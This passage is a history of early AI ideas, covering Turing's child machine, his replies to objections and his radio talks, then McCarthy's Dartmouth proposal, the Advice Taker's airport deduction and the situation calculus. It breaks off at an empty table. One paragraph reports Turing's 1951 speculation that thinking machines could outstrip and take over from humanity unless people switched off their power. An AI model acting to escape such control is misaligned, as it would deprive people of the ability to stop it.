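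That left the program. His estimate of sixty programmers, each producing 1,000 digits a day, comes from the same figure for storage:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Sixty people could just fill the machine by hand before the century ended, provided they took no days off.

Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

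### The child machine

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one for an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

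Turing's child-machine plan saves labour only if a child's brain starts with little built-in mechanism, and he gave no evidence that it does. If a baby inherits a great deal of mechanism, the child program could take as long to write as the adult one.

He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learnt, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution:

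| In evolution | In building a child machine |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the machine |
| Mutations | Changes to that structure |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter |

Turing thought an experimenter could improve the child machine faster than evolution could. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and evolution depends on random mutations. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

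The machine's lessons would have to differ from a normal child's. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and if it went to school the other children would make fun of it. Turing did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

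Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine should become less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. This is closer to modern reinforcement learning than the P-type machine of 1948 was, in which a single pleasure signal fixed a choice permanently. Turing added that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings.

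Rewards and punishments carry very little information, though. A pupil taught only through them receives at most one bit from each. Turing's example is a child who must discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to recite, by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". Picking out one of 26 letters takes nearly five yes-or-no questions on average, because log₂ 26 is about 4.7. A text of 1,000 letters would then need some 4,700 answers, and about half of them would be blows.

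Turing wrote that the teacher would also need "unemotional" channels for communicating with the machine. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher could then send orders through the unemotional channels and use far fewer rewards and punishments.

Turing also wanted the machine to do some things at random, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He illustrated this with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. His example favours the systematic method, because counting up from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, at the 31st attempt, while random guesses would take about 149 attempts on average. Random search is more attractive when there are many solutions and a systematic search might begin in a long stretch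 without any. Turing supposed that teaching was such a problem, because many patterns of behaviour would satisfy a teacher.

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. Programmers at the time wanted a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, which they would have to give up with a learning machine. He thought learning would help in the imitation game, since learnt processes never give completely certain results and an educated machine would therefore make humanlike mistakes without special coaching.

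Turing suggested two ways to start teaching a machine. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it spoken English by pointing at things and naming them. In 1948 he had doubted that a machine could learn a language without a body. In 1950 he did not know which approach was right and wanted researchers to try both.

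### A child that can already reason

The child machine could be complex. If the builders gave it "a complete system of logical inference" from the start, Turing wrote, definitions and propositions would fill most of its memory, and each proposition would have a status, such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority.

Some of the propositions are *imperatives*, or orders, such as the teacher's "Do your homework now". The machine starts the homework by inference from the rule that everything the teacher says is true. The same inference turns any other order into an action, so the machine needs no separate mechanism for each new one.

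At any moment, the rules of logic allow a great many steps but do not determine which to take next. According to Turing, these choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both reason soundly. He wanted further imperatives to guide the choices, such as not using a slower method once a quicker one is known. The teacher could supply some of these imperatives, and the machine could work out others from experience. Turing does not explain how, although a machine that chose badly might never start its homework.

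He did not require the machine's reasoning to satisfy strict logicians either. Logicians sort classes into a hierarchy of *types* to avoid contradictions. Turing thought the machine could do without the hierarchy if it obeyed a rule such as using only classes that fall within one the teacher has mentioned. He compared such a rule to an instruction not to go too near the edge of an unfenced cliff, which can keep people from falling as well as a fence can.

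### Replies to the critics

Nearly half of the paper deals with nine objections. A few have dated badly, including one based on telepathy. Turing believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". People still raise the objections that follow.

**Consciousness.** Jefferson had demanded that a machine feel what it writes. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine. The same would be true of other people, whom we credit with thought by "polite convention". He then imagined an oral examination on a sonnet whose first line compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests a spring day instead, and the machine says that it would not scan. A winter's day would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one.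 When the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, the machine replies that a winter's day means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

This is a good reply to anyone who asks for proof of thought from machines but not from people. It is weaker about feeling, because other people have brains and bodies like ours, which gives us a reason besides their conversation to suppose that they feel as we do. Turing agreed that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

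**Gödel's theorem.** The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing's own theorem of 1936 applies a similar limit directly to machines. Turing gave an example of the kind of question on which a machine must fail: will a given machine ever answer "yes" to any question? Suppose someone asks machine M this about a machine X. Whatever question X receives, it computes M's answer to the question about X and gives the opposite answer. If M answers "no", X answers "yes", and if M answers "yes", X only ever answers "no". M is wrong in both cases, so it can avoid a mistake only by never answering.

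Turing gave several reasons why the theorem does not place people above machines in general, though a person who sees M fail may feel superior to it. He replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to take much pride in catching a machine in one. A person who outdoes M has also beaten only one machine, and another may well answer the question that M could not. In 1947 he had made a different point, that the theorem leaves room for machines that sometimes make mistakes.

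Turing responded to Lady Lovelace's objection that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and has no pretensions to originate anything. He agreed with Hartree that this described the machines she knew, not every possible machine. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked a machine that learns. He rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he calculated hurriedly. He blamed the claim on the false idea that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes in the fact, when working them out can produce something new.

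Turing also made a more hopeful comparison, between minds and atomic piles, or nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one idea for each idea they receive. A few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that the comparison was one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

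Turing listed things people said a machine could never do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suggested that people believe such claims because every machine they have seen was ugly and good for only one narrow purpose. He compared this to the way most English children conclude that everybody speaks English. He attributed much of these machines' limitations to their small storage, and treated the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour as a complaint about storage capacity.

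Turing took two items on the list more seriously. He argued that critics who say machines cannot make mistakes confuse mechanical faults with false conclusions. A machine in perfect order can still type "0 = 1", or generalise wrongly from its evidence. He also rejected the claim that a machine cannot think about itself, because a machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. He expected this in the near future. He said less about love and kindness, and his argument there shows only that the critics' evidence is poor.

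The argument from **informality of behaviour** holds that humans are not machines because no rulebook tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver knows to stop at red and go at green, but may not know what to do if both lights come on together. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which we follow consciously, from laws of behaviour, which describe us whether we know them or not, such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws of behaviour.

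Failure to find the laws is poor evidence that none exist. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. It followed exact laws and used only 1,000 units of storage, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. This is perhaps his most convincing reply to an objection, because he had a working example.

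### On the radio in 1951

In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast five talks by British computer pioneers, which Allan Jones describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing gave the second, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May. He argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, every digital computer does, because a suitable program can make it imitate that machine. He said this assumes that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on the basis of quantum mechanics. He said the computer would also need enough storage, probably at least a hundred times that of the Manchester machine.

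Even then, someone would have to write the program. Turing compared this to writing a book about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying.

He also developed his response to Lovelace's dictum further than he had in the paper. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but argued that we need not understand what our orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand how it grows. If a program did something interesting that its author had not expected, Turing would say that the machine had originated something.

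Around June, Turing was less confident in a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley. He wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between brain and machine would fail, but that imitating a brain probably required immensely more storage than anyone had, and "possibly more than we shall ever have". Even with enough storage, he wrote, people might not find the program.

Turing wrote another talk in about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. In it, he explained what would count as good evidence of machine intelligence. He conceded that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any given range of tests, but thought it would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake, which argument would not correct. A machine that learnt from experience would impress him more. He suggested that such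 a machine keep "indexes of experiences", lists of the situations it had met, what it did in each and how things turned out, and consult them when it had to choose.

Turing warned against selecting a machine's experiences so that they build it into a form planned in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. His own 1948 experiment was cheating by this standard, because he had worked out the machine's complete table before he started to reward it.

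Turing considered in both talks what would happen if the work succeeded. He was bolder in the *'51 Society* talk, where he expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people fear that machines will take over. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep the machines in their place, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments. He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake humans too, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

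### "At least 100 years"

Turing last discussed the test in public in January 1952, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He changed the rules so that a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges repeatedly. The jury sometimes questions a man instead of a machine, so it cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it takes in a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

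The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Braithwaite, Jefferson and Newman pressed Turing on the details. He said the jury could ask anything, and the questions need not really be questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions". He also said the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. This makes it hard to accept Gonçalves's view that special preparation disqualifies a machine. Turing objected to a teacher who plans the result of the machine's learning in advance, but he plainly allowed deceptive answers.

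Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing said at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later, although in 1950 he had predicted partial success by about 2000. Proudfoot uses the reply to reject the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000.

The two dates are for different achievements. In the forecast for 2000, an average interrogator has five minutes, enough for only a handful of typed exchanges, and the machine succeeds even if the interrogator is right 70 per cent of the time. Newman was asking about a contest in which the questioners could pursue any subject as far as they liked. A machine might get through a few minutes of small talk decades before it could succeed in such a contest.

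Turing's statement of May 1951 is harder to reconcile with his other forecasts. He told his radio audience that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to guess whether a person or a machine was answering. He did not mention a time limit for the questioning or an error rate. He may have been simplifying the 1950 forecast for listeners who had not read it, or he may have grown more cautious in the eight months before he answered Newman.

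## McCarthy's Dartmouth proposal and the Advice Taker, 1955 to 1959

McCarthy's first idea for an intelligent machine was a pair of connected finite automata, not a computer program. He began working it out at the California Institute of Technology, according to Nilsson, and took it with him to Princeton in 1949. One automaton would act as a brain and the other as its environment, and each would take the other's output as its input. When the brain acted, the environment would change state and send back a new signal, which would then change the brain's state.

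McCarthy dropped the scheme as a bad idea, despite von Neumann's encouragement, because it gave him no way to represent knowledge. An automaton that remembers twenty independent yes-or-no facts needs 2^20 states, a little over a million. If one of those facts is whether the car is at home, it is true in half of the states and false in the rest, and no single row of the state table records it. Adding a twenty-first fact would double the number of states. McCarthy also thought that brains somehow hold explicit knowledge and reason about it, and he would not have found such knowledge in the brain automaton even if it had behaved intelligently. Someone else later reinvented the scheme and published it, and McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that it was a bad idea then too.

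### The table of answers

In the summer of 1952 McCarthy worked at Bell Laboratories with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They decided to collect a volume of papers on automata, and in May 1953 they invited Turing to contribute. Turing declined, according to Gonçalves. He had spent two years on the mathematics of how living things take shape and expected to get back to cybernetics "very shortly", but he died a year later.

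The volume came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. In their preface, McCarthy and Shannon liked that what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking avoids any notion of consciousness or ego. They also considered it a rather strong criterion, which no machine of the time could begin to satisfy.

Their objection, which Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, was that a machine could satisfy the definition by looking up every reply in a kind of dictionary. The dictionary has to cover the history of the conversation as well as the latest question, or the machine would fail as soon as someone asked what they had just been talking about. Suppose a questioner types 100 words in five minutes and has only ten sensible choices for each word. The dictionary then needs 10^100 entries for the final reply alone. Gonçalves reports a more careful calculation by the computer scientist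 Stuart Shieber, who found that a machine relying on memory alone could keep up a conversation for less than a minute, even if its memory equaled the estimated information capacity of the known universe.

So the table doesn't undermine the test as a practical criterion. But the arithmetic leaves open McCarthy and Shannon's intuition that how a machine finds its answers matters as well as what the answers are. Turing partly shared this view, since in 1951 he valued learning from experience above good results on a range of tests.

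McCarthy's account of what the field owed Turing changed. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a recollection he wrote without consulting documents, he traced the idea of using stored-program computers for AI to Turing's 1950 paper. By 2007 he had moved the date back to Turing's 1947 lecture, and thought Turing might also have been the first to prefer programming computers to building special machines. He credited Turing with having the idea first, but that does not show that the lecture influenced McCarthy, who recalled that he had hardly thought about using computers for AI until 1955.

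### A name and a proposal

Most of the papers submitted to *Automata Studies* disappointed McCarthy. He had hoped for work on intelligent machines, but only one or two contributors wrote about them. Shannon had insisted on a modest title for the volume, so McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" with his next project and called it *artificial intelligence*. He vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before, but no one ever found an earlier use. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* describes this as apparently its first appearance.

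McCarthy moved to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in February 1955 and spent that summer at IBM, with a group led by Nathaniel Rochester, one of the designers of the company's 701 computer. He had heard of a successful summer study on a defence topic, and thought that several people working full time on AI might make similar progress. Rochester and Shannon joined him in proposing a summer of joint research, along with Marvin Minsky, a friend from Princeton who had built a machine to simulate learning in nerve networks. They sent their plan to the Rockefeller Foundation on 31 August 1955.

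In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men. They based it on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a carefully chosen group to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

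| Topic | What the four proposers had in mind |
|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Present machines may be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but the main obstacle is that nobody can write programs that make full use of them |
| Language | Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture |
| Neuron nets | How to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts |
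| Size of a calculation | Trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, so researchers need a way to measure efficiency, and for that a theory of how complex functions are |
| Self-improvement | A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself |
| Abstractions | Classify the kinds of abstraction and find ways for machines to form them from sensory and other data |
| Randomness and creativity | Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness, guided by intuition |

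Gonçalves contrasts the conjecture with Turing's plan. In his reading, the four proposers thought of a machine as something that follows precise instructions, whereas Turing expected it to get most of its behaviour from experience. This contrast is too sharp, though it fits McCarthy better than it fits the group. The conjecture explicitly covers learning, and a programmer can describe a learning procedure exactly without describing what the machine will learn. Two of the proposal's seven topics are also neuron nets and self-improvement.

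Each proposer also described what he would work on himself. Shannon wanted to develop model brains and model environments together, starting with simple, indifferent environments and progressing in easy stages. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. He pointed out that a computer that executed a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps would produce only chaos, so foresight had to guide the randomness.

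McCarthy chose to focus on language because he did not believe that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would ever lead to very complicated behaviour. He thought it had to work at a higher level, where people form conjectures and test them, and people seemed to use language for that. He also thought English had advantages that no formal language had. Arguments in English can be short, and speakers can use it to set up any other language or to comment on their progress on a problem. He expected that English, if completely formulated, would contain rules for guessing as well as rules for proving.

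Logicians had designed their languages to be easy to describe and to make proofs easy to check, but nobody had tried to make formal proofs as short as informal ones. McCarthy proposed an artificial language in which a short English statement would have a short counterpart. It would include notions such as physical object and event. He hoped to use this language to program a machine to learn to play games well and do other tasks.

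The definition of the AI problem as making a machine do things that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving" comes from a mailing list that circulates with the proposal, though writers often quote it as part of the proposal itself. The list, headed "People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem", mentions people who took part in the Dartmouth project, so it must be later than August 1955, and Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop* dates it to 1956. Gonçalves sees Turing's test behind the definition, and the two are clearly alike in using human behaviour as the standard for a machine. But the definition is much easier to meet. A program that plays good draughts would meet it, because people would call that behaviour intelligent in a human, but the same program would fail the imitation game at the first question.

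### The summer of 1956

The four asked for $13,500, though the items in their budget add up to only $13,000. More than half of the request was for six salaries of $1,200 each. McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, receiving $7,500, and not spending all of it. The grant came through in December, when most of the people they wanted already had firm plans for the summer.

Some people invited to the Dartmouth workshop never came, and almost all the rest came for short periods that did not always overlap. McCarthy recalled no real joint work. Those already working on AI continued with their own approaches, and those who worked mainly on something else did not switch to AI.

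Only two groups had results from running programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who stayed only a few days, reported on the Logic Theorist, or Logic Theory Machine, which they had developed with Cliff Shaw. It searched for proofs in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to narrow the search. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that he and Minsky had theories, and at the AAAI Fellows' Symposium he named Newell and Simon as the stars of the Dartmouth meeting.

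The meeting did lead to two later projects. Minsky suggested that a program proving theorems in geometry should consult a diagram and try to prove only what is true in it. If a step requires two angles to be equal and they plainly differ in the drawing, the program can drop that step without searching for a proof. Rochester liked the idea and gave it to Herbert Gelernter, a new recruit with a doctorate in physics, who had a working geometry program by 1959. McCarthy took from Newell, Simon and Shaw the idea of storing data as lists. He disliked their programming language, and his search for a better one led to Lisp.

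McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that his hope of substantial progress in a summer had been "very much over optimistic". He gave several reasons over the years, including the halved grant and the participants' attachment to their own research. In his slides *Dartmouth and Beyond*, he said the main reason was that AI had many more difficulties than anyone knew in 1956. This is the most convincing of the three, because a full grant and more cooperative participants might have produced a better summer but are unlikely to have produced a theory of abstraction or a formal language with the virtues of English. He thought the meeting mattered chiefly because it named the subject and stated the long-term goal openly. When he and Minsky asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an AI project two years later, they met with enthusiasm rather than incomprehension.

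### A program that people can tell things

McCarthy presented his own design in 1958 at a conference in Teddington, home of the laboratory where Turing had designed the ACE. He started from the observation that programs could already solve problems that demand high intelligence in people, but could not carry out verbal reasoning that almost anyone finds trivial.

The Advice Taker was to solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. People would be able to improve it by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked or what it already knew. This required the program to work out the obvious consequences of a statement on its own. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy made this ability his criterion, saying that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences"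 of what it is told and what it already knows. He defined neither "sufficiently wide" nor "immediate", so designers could use the criterion as a goal but could not measure success by it.

The Logic Theorist and Gelernter's program also manipulated formal sentences, but their programmers had written the heuristics into the code. McCarthy wanted to express the heuristics as formal sentences too, so that a user could change how the program searched by telling it something.

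McCarthy still hoped for programs that would eventually learn from experience as well as people do. Samuel's draughts program was far from this. It adjusted the weights it gave various features of a position and avoided repeating moves that had once led to a lost position. Samuel had foreseen both kinds of change. McCarthy did not believe any existing or proposed scheme could discover an idea as abstract as the opposition in draughts, which concerns who will run out of good moves first.

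One could let a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, in the form of nerve networks, Turing machines or computer programs, and keep the good ones. McCarthy saw two obstacles. Interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones. Worse, a small change in an idea usually requires a large and complicated change in the wiring or the code. He compared this to heredity by blueprint, where a random alteration would usually produce a wart or parts that did not fit. From this he drew up five features that a system would need in order to develop human intelligence:

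1. It can represent every possible behaviour.
2. It can express interesting changes in behaviour simply.
3. It can improve every aspect of its behaviour except the most routine, including the mechanism that does the improving.
4. It has, or develops, a notion of partial success, because clear successes and failures are too rare on hard problems.
5. It can create subroutines and judge which are worth keeping, though a subroutine is seldom good or bad in itself.

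The Advice Taker mainly addressed the second. McCarthy's guiding principle was that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it." This is sound as a warning about representation, since a program cannot arrive at an idea it has no means of expressing, but it is doubtful as a general truth about learning. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by being told how, and Samuel's program found useful weights that no one had given it.

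Programmers instruct a computer mostly with imperatives, such as "add these numbers" or "go to step 7", while people instruct one another mostly with declarative sentences about the situation and only a few imperatives. McCarthy granted that a computer carries out imperatives faster and that they require no prior knowledge. But with declarative sentences, the hearer can work out the consequences, and the speaker can rely on what the hearer already knows. Their order also matters much less, so an instructor can add an afterthought without rewriting the whole procedure.

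### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the design with the example of a man who is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. His car is also at home, so he must walk to it and drive. The program starts with 17 premises. In them, an arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side", and single lowercase letters such as *x*, *y* and *z* stand for anything.

| No. | Premise | Meaning |
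|---|---|---|
| 1 | `at(I, desk)` | I am at the desk |
| 2 | `at(desk, home)` | The desk is at home |
| 3 | `at(car, home)` | The car is at home |
| 4 | `at(home, county)` | Home is in the county |
| 5 | `at(airport, county)` | The airport is in the county |
| 6 | `at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)` | A place within a place within a third is within the third |
| 7, 8 | `transitive(at)` and a rule for all transitive relations | A more abstract way to obtain premise 6 |
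| 9 | `walkable(a), at(p, a), at(q, a), at(I, p) → can(go(p, q, walking))` | Inside a walkable area, I can walk from where I am to any other place |
| 10 | `drivable(a), at(p, a), at(q, a), at(car, p), at(I, car) → can(go(p, q, driving))` | Inside a drivable area, if I am in the car, I can drive from where it is to any other place |
| 11 | `walkable(home)` | One can walk around at home |
| 12 | `drivable(county)` | One can drive around the county |
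| 13 | `did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)` | After going somewhere, I am there |
| 14 | `want(at(I, airport))` | I want to be at the airport |
| 15 | `(x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z)` | If *x* makes action *y* possible and *y* leads to *z*, then from *x* one can achieve *z* by *y* |
| 16 | `canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v)` | Two such steps combine into a plan |
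| 17 | `x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)` | If *x* holds and a plan leads from it to something I want, do the first step |

The word `canachult` is short for "can achieve ultimately". The program's only rule of inference is to substitute particular things for the letters in a premise and, if the left side then matches facts it has, conclude the right side. It reaches eight conclusions this way, and the last one starts the walk.

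| Line | Conclusion | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|
| A | `at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking))` | 9, with 2, 3 and 11 |
| B | `at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving))` | 10, with 3, 4, 5 and 12 |
| C | `did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car)` | 13 |
| D | `did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport)` | 13 |
| E | `canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car))` | 15, with A and C |
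| F | `canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport))` | 15, with B and D |
| G | `canachult(at(I, desk), prog(walk, drive), at(I, airport))`, where `walk` and `drive` are short for the two trips in E and F | 16, with E and F |
| H | `do(go(desk, car, walking))` | 17, with 1, 14 and G |

In line A, the program substitutes `home` for *a*, `desk` for *p* and `car` for *q* in premise 9. Home is walkable, and the desk and the car are both there, so three of the four conditions hold. The program keeps the fourth, that I am at the desk, as an "if". Line B does the same with the county. Here the "if" is essential because I am not yet in the car, and it lets the program work out what I could do from the car before I move.

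Lines C and D give the place where each trip would end. Line E combines A and C to show that walking gets me from the desk to the car. Line F combines B and D to show that driving gets me from the car to the airport. Since F begins where E ends, premise 16 chains them into the plan in line G. I am at the desk and want to be at the airport, so premise 17 yields an order to carry out the first step. The program obeys orders that it deduces, so it begins that step.

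As it stands, the program would stop at the car, because premise 17 applies only to plans with two parts and one part is now left. McCarthy knew he needed a way to treat a single action as a one-step plan, but had not worked out the details. The premises also don't account for time. Once the man has driven off, `at(car, home)` is false, but no rule removes it. The general difficulty of stating what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged later became known as the frame problem.

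McCarthy also had to explain how the program would choose these 17 premises from all its stored facts. He placed any intelligence the program might have in this choice, not in the deduction routine. Each object would have a *property list*, a file of things worth saying about it. The year 1776 is an object to most Americans because they have something filed under it, while the number 3812 is not. The program would look first under `want(at(I, airport))`, probably find nothing, and then try the more general `want(at(I, x))`. There it would find the rules about walking, driving and arriving, along with an instruction to check where it is, which supplies premise 1. Under `want(x)` it would find the rules about plans. To find the remaining facts, it would work upwards from both ends of the journey, from desk to home to county and from airport to county, until the two paths met.

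### Half-baked ideas

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the Teddington audience that the paper belonged in the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, which someone had recently proposed. He first attacked the premise that `at` is transitive. If `at` means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", applying the premise repeatedly puts everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had only meant the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. He could have added that the deduction never uses premises 6 to 8, because premises 1 to 5 already give every location it needs.

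Bar-Hillel's objection to the conclusion was stronger. He doubted that "walk to your car" could follow by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The answer also depends on the current time, the departure time, the distance and the car's speed. The problem lies in premise 17, under which the program orders the first step of any plan that would work, without comparing it with other plans. If the program were given a rule about taxis, it would also deduce an order to take one. McCarthy answered that he meant the example to help people think about kinds of reasoning, not to be a practical solution. The program's deductions were meant to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee that its premises were true.

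Bar-Hillel also saw no point in McCarthy's remark that a machine as good as a person at finding its way would already have nearly all the premises in memory. McCarthy explained that he wanted to rule out a form of cheating. If a county has *n* places, there are *n*(*n* − 1) sentences of the form "one can drive from this place to that one", or 9,900 for 100 places. People do not remember them all, so the machine had to derive the one it needed from general facts.

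The decisive question, according to Bar-Hillel, was how a machine with millions of facts would find the relevant ones. People often fail at this, and he did not think any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant for any problem. McCarthy had offered only the sketch about property lists, and promised to formalise the heuristics in another paper before starting to program. Bar-Hillel had the stronger argument on this point. The sketch works for the airport problem because McCarthy, who knew the solution, decided which facts to put on which list.

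McCarthy and Bar-Hillel agreed that practical problems would need a far more complex model. McCarthy maintained that the conceptual difficulties were already present in the small example, and that once they were solved there, the rest would be easy to add. Bar-Hillel thought the gap was so enormous that he doubted anyone had taken even the first step across it. Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition at MIT, objected that a technical criticism does not make an idea half-baked, but he also said, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

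### Turing's pupil and McCarthy's

Turing considered giving his child machine a complete system of logical inference, and the Advice Taker resembles that version. Both machines store propositions and act when they deduce an imperative. Turing and McCarthy both thought the difficulty was in choosing, though Turing meant choosing among the many steps that logic allows and McCarthy meant choosing among the premises. Both wanted a teacher to be able to give the machine the rules for choosing as sentences. McCarthy's short list of references does not include Turing, and he may well have reached these ideas independently.

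Turing's machine starts its homework because the teacher has told it to, whereas the Advice Taker receives a goal and some facts and works out for itself that it should walk to the car. However, Turing's propositions differ in status, while McCarthy's premises all have the same status, so the Advice Taker cannot treat one as less certain than another.

Turing and McCarthy also disagreed about what should come first. Turing considered logic optional. With or without it, his machine would learn through rewards, punishments and chance. McCarthy wanted to build a program that people could tell things, and only then try to build one that learned. He hoped people might teach the program to learn by telling it how. Neither man thought the instructor needed to understand the machine's inner workings. Turing expected learning to change the machine in ways nobody had planned, leaving its teacher largely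 ignorant of how it worked. McCarthy's instructor could ignore the inner workings because the effect of a declarative sentence depends so little on the state of the program that receives it. Anyone who wanted to know what the program believed could read its sentences.

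## McCarthy's attempt to write common sense in logic, 1963 to 2007

The Advice Taker's premises included the fact that the car was at home, but the program had no way to represent the car moving elsewhere. A planning program has to distinguish what is true now, what will be true after its next step, and what would be true if it did something else. McCarthy (1963), in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, made these distinctions by tying every changeable fact to a *situation*, the complete state of affairs at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program would hold only some facts about each one, such as that it is raining or that I am at home in situation *s*. He called anything that varies from situation to situation a *fluent*, Newton's word for a quantity that changes with time.

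McCarthy tried the scheme on the problem of a monkey in a room with a box in one corner and a bunch of bananas hanging out of reach. From seven statements about the room and some general axioms about causes and abilities, he proved that the monkey can get the bananas by moving the box under them and climbing up. He left aside how a monkey, or a program, might find the proof, and he never found a good answer to that question.

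### Painting and moving blocks

By 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had given the *situation calculus* its usual notation, in which `result(e, s)` stands for the situation that follows when event *e* happens in situation *s*. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986) illustrates this notation with blocks that a robot can move and paint. Below, `∧` means "and" and `¬` means "not", while *x* and *y* stand for any blocks, *l* for any place, *c* for any colour and *s* for any situation.

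| No. | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
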